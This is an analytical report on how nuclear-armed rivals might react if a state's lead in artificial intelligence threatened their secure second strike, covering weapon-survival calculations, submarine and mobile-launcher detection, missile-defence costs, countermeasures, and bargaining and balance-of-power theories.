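# How rivals would respond if AI superiority threatened their nuclear second strike

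## What a secure second strike is and how AI could threaten it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. On the usual account, the expectation of retaliation keeps them from attacking one another. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with damage the attacker would not accept. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give secure second strikes much of the credit for keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A secure second strike depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find or cannot destroy in time, mostly missiles carried on submarines and on large trucks that move between hiding places.

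A big enough lead in artificial intelligence might let one state find another's second-strike weapons or block their use. Here, "AI leader" means the state with such a lead (the United States, in most of the literature), and "rival" means a nuclear-armed state whose forces the leader could threaten.

No country has gained an AI advantage that threatens a rival's second strike. Zatsepina (2026) concedes in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a study of AI and Russian ideas of deterrence, that much of the discussion is still conceptual because there is so little data. The evidence on how rivals would respond is therefore indirect. It consists of calculations of how many weapons would survive, theories of how states behave, the history of earlier scares, current military programmes and diplomacy, experiments and wargames, and specialists' forecasts.

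### Why surviving weapons matter more than totals

*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the RAND Corporation strategist Wohlstetter (1958), is the classic statement of what a second strike requires. He argued that to deter an attack, a force must be able to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the ten bombs would arrive. He put a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack at around one in a million, even if the bombers were at ten separate sites in shelters that could withstand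 anything short of being inside the bomb crater. A large force can be just as vulnerable, since one old bomb might destroy many modern aircraft on the ground.

Experts disagree about how much of an arsenal has to survive, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics hold that if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States, so the gain is close to worthless. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation a state would suffer without eliminating it. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The tools for damage limitation are missile defence and counterforce, which means targeting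 an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities.

The dispute matters for any forecast because a rival cannot assume that the people planning against it share the academics' view. So the rival has reason to react well before the AI leader could carry out a disarming strike, a first strike that destroys all or nearly all of an opponent's ability to retaliate.

The ability to launch a disarming strike would be valuable to a state even if it never used it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives two reasons why nuclear threats rarely work as coercion. Carrying out a threat against a state that can retaliate would be irrational, so the target does not believe it. There is also a strong norm against using nuclear weapons, known as the nuclear taboo. If the target lost its second strike, only the taboo would still make the threat less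 credible.

At present, a weak nuclear state can refuse a strong one's demands. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy notes, but there are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do on matters such as territory or regime survival, because pressing harder raises the risk of nuclear war. If only the AI leader's rival faced that risk, the leader could state its terms in a crisis and wait, and the rival would have to concede or fight a war in which it could not retaliate. Strategists call the leader's position nuclear primacy. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a state with primacy could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and that this leverage alone could reorder world politics.

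There are reasonable objections to the idea that AI superiority would lead to a successful first strike. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Overwhelming technical superiority did not bring it victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. Lalwani also asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon, given that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. These objections seem right about the attacker, but they do little to reassure the rival, which has to plan for a president who does trust the system. Wohlstetter had already warned against basing deterrence on uncertainty. The attacker can also wait to strike until the odds look best.

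Lalwani and Winter-Levy name three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable their command and control, or intercept the missiles that survive. Each corresponds to one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. Because a weapon has to clear every hurdle, a state that led in AI might leave a rival with very few weapons able to reach their targets, even if it were good but not perfect at all three.

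### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos are in publicly known locations, so they rely on thick concrete and on launching their missiles quickly. Mobile launchers survive by moving in short bursts, at night or under cloud, between tunnels, bridges and netting. The ocean hides submarines because seawater is almost opaque to radar and distorts sound. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

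AI might help an attacker chiefly by combining data from many sensors. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Finding mobile launchers in images is a familiar pattern-recognition problem, and China's parades in Beijing provide pictures of the vehicles for training. An algorithm would not need to pinpoint every launcher, because narrowing the area where one might be also reduces the area the attacker must cover with warheads. At sea, software could combine sonar with data from magnetic detectors, which pick up steel hulls, and from satellite radar, which can show a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions. Pimpale also suggests that satellites could use pulses of light to detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them.

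Specialists disagree about when, and for whom, concealment would fail. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, expected it to fail within 20 or 25 years. But in *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) also expected the major powers to lose it at about the same time, because each would keep up with the others' technology. If they did not keep up, the world could have a single AI leader. Winter-Levy is more doubtful that concealment will fail that soon, at least at sea, and cites work by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Underwater drones have short endurance, and navies can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through a loudspeaker. One submarine may also carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would have failed.

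On this evidence, the trucks look more exposed than the submarines, but they are also cheaper to protect. A rival could hang nets over roads, deploy dummy vehicles and drive the trucks faster, all without matching the AI leader's technology.

### Disabling command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, people and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. The American network has more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts.

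AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but a cyber operation that blinds early-warning sensors or delays an order to retaliate seems more plausible. A delay may be enough, because it gives the attacker's other weapons time to arrive. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model is skilled at finding software flaws, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. He expects attackers to use AI to confuse the system, slow it down or reduce its operators' confidence in it.

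An intruder in a nuclear command network has to keep its access for a long time, and its discovery could itself start a war. The attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, only on a model built from incomplete intelligence. Some command bunkers are also 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit may not reach them. States have planned for the loss of their leaders too. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Cyber attack is the hardest of the three routes for outsiders to judge because governments keep both the flaws in their systems and the repairs secret.

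### Intercepting what survives

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time the defence must detect the launch, track what may be hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. AI could help identify decoys and predict trajectories, although a rival can spoil the training data by staging misleading missile tests.

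Cost has been the larger barrier. Pimpale measures it with a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds with what that weapon costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the AI leader. In his example, the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, which makes stopping a missile cheaper than adding one.

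A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. By his own figures, two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, devote 31 to 51 per cent of their spending to production, which includes physical labour and bought-in parts. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production and components. But interceptors used after a first strike would face only the surviving missiles. If most of a rival's missiles were destroyed on the ground, each one it managed to launch would have effectively cost it far more than $1 million.

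A rival could also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles, which space-based interceptors could not stop.

### Which states depend on which forces

Russia spreads its nuclear missiles across silos, road-mobile launchers and submarines, so that a first strike is less likely to destroy them all. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 327 land-based launchers, 198 of them road-mobile, and 13 missile submarines. Russia also keeps forces ready to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land.

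China has the same three kinds of missile force, but a different weakness. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), it keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, and its early-warning system is still under development. In a surprise attack, the attacker might therefore not need to find every launcher, provided it could destroy the warheads before crews fitted them to the missiles. Chinese and Russian submarines, however, generally patrol close to home, where their own navies can protect them.

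Britain's nuclear force is entirely on submarines. Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, but if a breakthrough in detection at sea exposed them, Britain would have no other nuclear force. France also relies mainly on submarines, but has some nuclear-armed aircraft. Because both countries are American allies, they would have most to fear if the AI leader were Russia or China.

AI endangers smaller nuclear arsenals more than larger ones. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, judge that large and varied forces will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, while states with smaller, less varied arsenals, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Of these three, North Korea is the most likely to be threatened by an American lead in AI. Israel, which does not acknowledge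 its arsenal, is in less danger because none of its enemies leads in AI.

### What a rival could do, and how soon

The options range from building missile silos to conceding. The delays are rough estimates based on what each step requires and how long similar programmes have taken.

| Response | What the rival does | How soon it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding or diversifying the arsenal | Builds more weapons, or new kinds that need different methods to defeat | About four years or more for silos and existing missile types; a decade or so for new missiles and submarines |
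| Hiding better | Disperses launchers, adds decoys and netting, cuts radio traffic | Days to months |
| Launch on warning | Prepares to fire before incoming missiles land | At once for Russia; years for a state without early-warning sensors |
| Predelegation | Gives lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions | Days to weeks |
| Automated launch | Builds a system that can order or carry out a launch without a further human decision | Probably years, less if it can adapt an older system |
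| Coalition | Joins other threatened states to share technology, warning or protection | Months to agree, years to change the military balance |
| Sabotage or preventive attack | Disrupts the AI leader's chips, training runs or data centres, or attacks them outright | Days to months, if it has prepared |
| Accommodation | Makes concessions or negotiates restraint instead of arming | Days for a concession, years for a treaty |

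New weapons take a long time to field, even for experienced states. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, according to Kristensen and Korda, and the American Sentinel is at least four years late. China has moved faster with silos. Its new silo fields became publicly known in 2021, and by 2025 the Pentagon assessed that they held more than 100 missiles.

Apart from better hiding, the military steps a rival could take within days tend to be dangerous. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm, and predelegation lets more people decide to launch. Even hiding has drawbacks, since launchers that drive faster have more accidents and crews that keep radio silence are harder to control. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only early, before the AI leader has trained the systems that matter.

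Whether a second strike stays secure then depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the rival adapts. If the AI leader is quicker, there will be a window of vulnerability in which it can destroy the rival's forces because countermeasures are not yet in place. Fields of interceptors and fleets of ocean sensors would take years to build, and the rival could see them being built. But Winter-Levy points out that better software for reading intelligence the United States already collects would leave almost no outward trace. A rival might therefore enter such a window without knowing it, or suspect one that did not exist.

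## What calculations show about surviving forces and the cost of restoring them

To judge whether it has entered a window of vulnerability, a rival has to estimate how many of its weapons would survive a first strike. Analysts outside government make the same estimate from public data. They work out how likely an attacker is to destroy each weapon, combine those chances across the force, and see what changes if the rival adds weapons, hides them better or buys a different kind. The arithmetic is easy, but the real inputs are secret, and small changes in them greatly alter the estimate.

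### How survival depends on the kill rate

Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. That chance is about 0.6 per cent if p is 0.95, 37 per cent if p is 0.99 and 90 per cent if p is 0.999. An attacker that raises p from 0.95 to 0.999 destroys only about five more launchers on average, but it becomes likely to destroy all 100, when before it was almost certain to leave at least one.

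Destroying every launcher is a strict test of success, and a government that believes in damage limitation might accept a few surviving. At p = 0.95, the chance that two or fewer launchers survive is about 12 per cent, twenty times the chance that none survive.

The obvious remedy is to build more launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes a larger arsenal as one way to offset better tracking and predicts arms races as a result. Doubling the force from 100 to 200 launchers always doubles the average number of survivors. If each launcher has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, doubling also cuts the chance that none survives from 37 to 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it cuts that chance only from 90 to 82 per cent. To reduce the chance that none survives to 1 per cent, the rival would need about 90 launchers if each had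 a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, about 460 at 99 per cent and about 4,600 at 99.9 per cent.

Hiding launchers better usually protects a rival more than building more of them. For a force of 100, lowering the attacker's kill rate from 99 to 95 per cent raises the expected number of surviving launchers from one to five. If the kill rate stayed at 99 per cent, the rival would need another 400 launchers to get the same result.

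Missile defence has the opposite effect, raising the effective value of p. If the attacker destroys 95 per cent of the launchers and its interceptors stop four in five of the missiles fired in retaliation, only 1 per cent of the original force gets through. The chance that nothing reaches its target rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent. Missile defence could therefore matter a great deal after a first strike, even if it would be hopeless against a full Russian attack.

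### When one discovery exposes the whole force

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers of one type look alike, use similar roads and follow the same radio procedures, so a method that finds one will probably find most of them.

An attacker might rely on a single detection method that has a 90 per cent chance of working. If it works, p, the chance of destroying a given launcher, is 0.999 for every launcher. If the rival has found a way to defeat it, p is only 0.5. The average kill rate is still about 95 per cent (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5), but the chance that none of the 100 launchers survives is about 81 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when each launcher's survival was independent of the others'.

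Adding more of the same launchers does little to reduce the chance that nothing survives, because whatever exposes the old ones also exposes the new ones. Doubling the force only cuts that chance from 81 per cent to 74. If the rival instead adds a few submarines, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of destroying them all by some unrelated method, it falls to about 8 per cent.

| Rival's force | How the attacker finds it | Chance that nothing survives |
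|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | Independently, p = 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 100 launchers | Independently, p = 0.99 | 37% |
| 200 launchers | Independently, p = 0.99 | 13% |
| 100 launchers | Independently, p = 0.999 | 90% |
| 100 launchers | One shared method, average kill rate 95% | 81% |
| 200 launchers | The same shared method | 74% |
| 100 launchers and a few submarines | The shared method for launchers; a separate one-in-ten chance against the submarines | 8% |

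Different kinds of weapon can therefore protect a rival better than more of the same kind. Much of the benefit in this example comes from submarines being hard to find. If the rival instead split its 100 launchers into two types, and the attacker had a separate method for each type, each method having a 90 per cent chance of working, the attacker's chance of success would fall only to 73 per cent. That would still protect the rival as well as doubling its force, without adding weapons.

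Variety also fails if the different weapons share another weakness. One cyber attack could cut off orders to both trucks and submarines if they rely on the same network. China's practice of storing most of its warheads away from its missiles creates a similar weakness on land.

Whether launchers survive also depends on where they are kept. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. If 100 launchers share ten garrisons, the attacker has ten targets. At a 99 per cent kill rate per garrison, the chance of destroying them all is 90 per cent. The rival could send the launchers out onto the roads, paying only for fuel and overtime. Even if the attacker somehow kept the same kill rate against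 each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would drop to 37 per cent.

A shared weakness also makes the attack riskier for the attacker. In the example with one detection method, there is a one in ten chance that the method fails and about 50 launchers survive. If each launcher's survival were independent of the others', with the same average kill rate, that many survivors would be practically impossible. A cautious president would probably not attack if there were a 10 per cent chance that 50 launchers would survive to retaliate, but the rival cannot know whether the attacker's analysts will report the method as 90 or 99 per cent reliable.

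### Estimates for silos and for China's arsenal

Silos are the easiest targets to model because their locations are known. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who have long argued that American counterforce is stronger than most people think, summarised their calculations in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They put the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. The chance rose because submarines could determine their own position more precisely and missile guidance had improved.

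When each warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would have needed about 25 warheads for a 90 per cent chance of destroying a given silo. With a 90 per cent chance per warhead, the attacker needs only one, and two would give a 99 per cent chance if their misses were independent. Lieber and Press use a force of 200 silos as an example. Firing two of the more effective warheads at each silo would leave two silos standing on average, with a 13 per cent chance of leaving none.

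None of this depends on AI, but it does require the missiles to still be in their silos when the warheads arrive, which is why launch on warning is so tempting. An even chance of firing in time would halve a rival's chance of losing everything, with almost no new hardware. But Pimpale points out that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. If those figures are right, a rival would have to decide faster as well as improve its sensors.

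Lieber and Press are less precise about mobile forces. They point out that the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have become available since. This is good evidence of a trend, but it does not give a value for p. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection limits the claim of a general "new era", although a rival's noisier submarines could be vulnerable even if American ones were not.

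China is the best-studied case of a force that might not survive. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine hypothetical attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu concludes that an attacker only had to be unsure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons for China to feel that it had an effective deterrent.

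For decades, China accepted a nuclear force that an American planner would have called inadequate. That is hard to reconcile with any forecast that assumes every state will do whatever it takes to defend a secure second strike. China's later construction of silos may mean that its standards have risen, or that it thinks the United States has become harder to deter.

Building more weapons has not clearly solved the problem either. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applied Wu's model to China's current forces and to a notional force for 2035, and found that the number of weapons able to retaliate would remain quite small. China had invested heavily in silos, and outside researchers found them in commercial satellite images. RAND analysts writing about American bombers in a war over Taiwan nevertheless start from the assessment that China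 now has a secure second strike. The conclusions may differ partly because the analysts have different views of how many surviving warheads are enough, since even a "quite small" number could destroy several American cities.

### Finding launchers and submarines that move

An attacker targeting a mobile launcher needs to know how long ago it was last seen. After t hours, a launcher with a top speed of v could be anywhere within a distance of vt from where it was seen, which is a circle with an area of πv²t². The area to search grows with the square of the time. At 40 kilometres an hour, it is about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and 20,000 after two. Real launchers have to follow roads and avoid rivers, so these figures are upper limits.

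AI and more frequent satellite passes could help the attacker a lot. Cutting the gap between sightings from an hour to 15 minutes shrinks by a factor of 16 the area a launcher could have reached, and the number of warheads needed to cover that area falls in proportion. But the area depends equally on the launcher's speed, so a launcher that drives twice as fast cancels the benefit of satellites that pass twice as often.

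The most detailed public estimate of what such tracking would require comes from Thomas MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, estimated how often they would detect moving launchers and how the attacker's uncertainty would grow between detections, and then planned attacks to cover the areas where the launchers might be. Tracking took 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin similarly doubted that an earlier American radar proposal could follow China's launchers continuously, but warned that the launchers might not survive an attack, given the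 size of the American arsenal.

A state with a big lead in AI might build MacDonald's satellites for much less than he estimated, which would remove cost as an obstacle. Rivals could still use countermeasures, which are the main basis for his conclusion.

Submarines present a harder search problem. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, starts with a simplified case in which a hunter looks for one submarine with a sensor that never misses at close range and never gives a false alarm. If the submarine stayed still, the hunter could sweep the whole area in time T and be certain of finding it. A moving submarine can enter water the hunter has already checked, so the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), which never reaches 100 per cent. The hunter needs about three times as long as a full sweep for a 95 per cent chance, and more than four times for 99 per cent.

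An attacker would also have to find every submarine at sea. If there were six, with one hunter searching for each, reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding them all would take nearly five times as long as a full sweep of the search area. The attacker would have to keep tracking the first ones found while it searched for the rest, because a submarine moving at even a slow 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 147,000 square kilometres a day after the last contact.

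Real sensors also give false alarms. Stefanick points out that software can catch more submarines by accepting weaker signals, but it will then mistake more ordinary noise for submarines too. A string of false contacts can look just like a real track. Once false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets altogether, and even unlimited computing power does not help because the data never contained the missing information. AI could still get more from the same sensors than current software does, but only up to the limit of what their data contain.

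A rival can use its own sensors to detect an attack submarine searching for its missile submarines. Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol near home, where their navies can put listening devices on the seabed. If those devices are three times as likely in any hour to detect the attack submarine as it is to detect the missile submarine, the devices will detect the attack submarine first three times out of four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its follower past the devices. For these reasons, Stefanick expects the technology that protects missile submarines to improve faster than the technology that threatens them for at least 20 years. The American navy trailed Soviet submarines successfully for parts of the Cold War, but he thinks it is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness it had then.

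His forecast, however, assumes that sensors and signal processing will improve in parallel in the United States, China and Russia. That assumption would fail if one country gained a large AI lead. A rival that had fallen far behind would keep the advantages of geography and home waters, but the 20-year estimate would be less reliable for it.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, relies less on that assumption because he asks what each technology could physically detect. He concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) highly unlikely in the coming decades. In a talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address the current limits on detection, and that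 satellites and laser pulses would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

That directly challenges Pimpale, whose argument relies on radar and laser satellites to expose submarines at scale. Sanchez has the stronger case on what known physics allows, since he made order-of-magnitude estimates for each type of sensor. His conclusion about AI is less certain because it rests on what published algorithms have demonstrated, and both AI research and classified naval work could have moved beyond them.

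### Cheap countermeasures and AI-assisted deception

Most of the rival's countermeasures to tracking are crude, but they can still work. Netting over a road lengthens the time between sightings, and the area the attacker must search grows with the square of that time. Decoys use up warheads. If an attacker has 100 warheads and cannot tell 100 launchers from 50 decoys, it will leave about 33 launchers untouched on average. Jamming adds noise, which forces the attacker to either miss more real targets or chase more false ones.

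MacDonald writes in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that some of these measures are already in place. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis, a rival could also destroy or blind satellites and move its launchers through the gap in coverage. That would be far more provocative than hanging nets, and she thinks it is less likely in peacetime.

All of this is cheap compared with new missiles, but a convincing decoy still costs money. It has to resemble a launcher in radar and infrared images as well as in photographs, and it has to move like one, because a decoy that never leaves its shed won't fool anyone for long. An AI system trained on years of images might also find a pattern that the crews had not noticed, such as how often support vehicles visit, and use it to tell real launchers from decoys. That would be another shared failure, because every decoy would become useless at once.

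Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will also help the side that is hiding its weapons. The attacker's software has to infer the truth from sensor data, and the rival controls part of that data. The rival could use AI to plan the movements of decoys, imitate the radio traffic of a real unit, or find the kinds of image that the attacker's software is likely to misread. On this view, better AI could make war more confusing instead of making every weapon visible.

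Geist's argument against the idea that AI must favour the seeker is persuasive, but it doesn't include a kill rate. A rival that is far behind might be trying to deceive a system it doesn't understand, and it could not test its decoys against the AI leader's actual software. The attacker would also be uncertain, since it could not check before the war which of its sightings were real.

### Whether cheap AI labour could reverse the cost-exchange ratio

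Pimpale argues that the AI leader could outspend its rivals and outpace these countermeasures, because cheap AI labour would reverse the cost-exchange ratio.

A rival that builds a silo for a single-warhead missile may already be spending more than the attacker needs to spend to counter it. On Lieber and Press's figures, two warheads have a 99 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and one missile can carry several warheads. Cheaper engineering would widen this difference in cost.

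Missile defence in space is much harder, because satellites cannot hover over a launch site, so most of a constellation is always over the wrong part of the world. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on a web forum, reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and a missile whose engines burn out faster would require many times more. The number needed also rises with the number of missiles launched together from the same area.

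Those 1,600 interceptors change the result of Pimpale's calculation. In his example an interceptor costs $100,000 and a missile $1 million, so the AI leader would spend $160 million on orbital interceptors to stop one more missile in a salvo. If the first strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival must spend $20 million on 20 missiles for one to survive. Even at Pimpale's favourable price, the defence costs eight times as much as the missiles. The defence is cheaper only if the first strike destroys more than about 99.4 per cent of the missiles. If interceptors cost a hundredth as much as missiles, that threshold falls to about 94 per cent.

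The United States might be able to outspend Russia even at an eight-to-one cost disadvantage, because Russia's economy is so much smaller. The same approach would be much less likely to work against China.

Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space, which he thinks a superpower's normal defence budget could cover once AI had reduced costs. By the forum essay's figure, that many could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that constellations of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would then have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. They also judge that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. Cheap labour would make interceptors cheaper to build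 and replace, but most of them would still be out of range of any one launch area at a given moment because of their orbits.

How far costs would fall is the least certain part of the argument. Even if research and administration were free at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, production would have to become three to five times cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold. Some of that saving could come from cheaper components. His example is the star tracker, a device that determines which way a satellite is pointing. Its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars, but it can sell for over $100,000 because the makers have to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales.

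Pimpale also cites an index that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. The index gives some idea of which work AI might affect, but it does not measure cost savings.

Pimpale acknowledges that the rest is assumption and calls his analysis qualitative. He assumes the timing of the automation and the leader's near-monopoly on its benefits. He also concedes that physical experiments could limit progress however capable the AI is, and that a rival could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. He replies that the leader would find ways around the countermeasures faster than the rival could devise new ones.

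That reply depends on how long the lead lasts. Pimpale estimates that an AI leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm its rivals, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With that gap, China's engineering costs would start to fall seven months after America's, well before the interceptors were in place. Russia is more exposed because it has no significant AI industry. Pimpale expects it to depend on open models several years behind the frontier, although the best open models now trail by months. Even with a good model, Russia would need the factories and money to use what it designed.

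## What theories of international politics predict

A rival that expected only 5 of its 100 launchers to survive a first strike might build more, keep them all on alert, attack the AI leader's data centres, or settle its dispute with the leader. Political scientists have several theories about how states choose among such options. Most date from the Cold War, and researchers have begun applying them to AI in the past few years.

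| Theory | Starting assumption | Predicted response | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | No higher authority protects states | Arming, and alliances with other threatened states | The rival sees the threat and has the time and money to answer it |
| Security dilemma | No state can be sure of another's intentions | An arms race, even if the AI leader only wants to be safe | Defensive and offensive preparations look alike |
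| Bargaining | War is wasteful, so states fight only if something blocks a deal | Preventive attack, or concessions if attacking costs too much | The rival expects to be much weaker later and cannot rely on the leader's promises |
| Brinkmanship | Nobody wants nuclear war, but any nuclear state can make it more likely | Steps that raise the risk of accidental war for both sides | The leader would still suffer badly in a nuclear war |

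A rival could do several of these things at once, so the theories are more useful for working out when a response becomes attractive than for predicting which one a rival will choose.

### Arming, allying and the security dilemma

Balance-of-power theory assumes that, without a world government, each state has to provide for its own survival. So when one state pulls ahead, the others build up their forces or ally against it. The intentions of the state leading in AI hardly matter, because its rivals cannot count on them staying friendly.

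Arming would help a second strike more directly than an alliance would. Allies can share warning data or technology, but they can't do much to hide each other's mobile missile launchers. An alliance could still help deter the AI leader, since disarming Russia would be far riskier if China might retaliate. But that would ask a lot of China, because retaliating on Russia's behalf would invite its own destruction.

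The theory is weakest on timing. It predicts that threatened states will restore the balance eventually, but the leader might be able to disarm a rival before the rival's new missiles are ready. A rival that waited for proof of the threat would probably act too late. The theory also does not easily explain why China accepted such a small nuclear force for decades.

The security dilemma, an idea closely associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The United States might want better surveillance satellites to find conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan, but the same satellites could also find nuclear ones. The political scientists Green and Long made this point in a 2017 exchange in *International Security*, arguing that even if Washington gave up damage limitation, it would keep buying many of the same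 sensors for other purposes, and China would probably assume the worst.

AI makes intentions and strength harder to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about who was ahead. A cautious rival would plan for the worse possibility and build more missile silos, which the leader might see as hostile.

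Charles Glaser, a political scientist, and Steve Fetter, a specialist in nuclear policy, argue that the United States and China could both meet their needs for deterrence if the United States stopped seeking the ability to destroy China's nuclear forces. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), they expect competition between the two countries to taper off in that case. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Green and Long doubt that a change in American forces would reassure China much, because they think political disputes drive the rivalry.

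### Why a weakening rival might act early

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He gave two main reasons, as Delaney explains in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* States conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so they misjudge each other. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain. Delaney thinks both problems, but especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

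Suppose an AI leader and its rival dispute something worth 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. Each side loses 10 points by fighting, whoever wins, so war now is worth an average of 40 to each. Both would prefer an even split, worth 50. But the leader will soon be strong enough to win nine times out of ten. War will then be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the rival, so the leader will refuse any settlement that gives the rival more than 20. If they settle halfway between 0 and 20, the rival gets 10, less than the 40 it could expect from fighting now.

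The leader would promise to keep the even split, because 50 is better than the 40 it would get from war today. But the rival knows that once the leader is stronger, it can demand 90, leaving the rival 10. Fighting now can be better for the rival even if it isn't sure the shift is coming. If it puts the chance at r, waiting is worth 50 − 40r on average, which is less than the 40 it would get from war today once r passes 25 per cent.

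A nuclear war would do far more than 10 points of damage. If fighting now would do the rival 200 points of harm, war would be worth −150 to it, and it would do better to accept 10 points or even nothing. So bargaining theory predicts either war or accommodation, depending on how much harm fighting would do.

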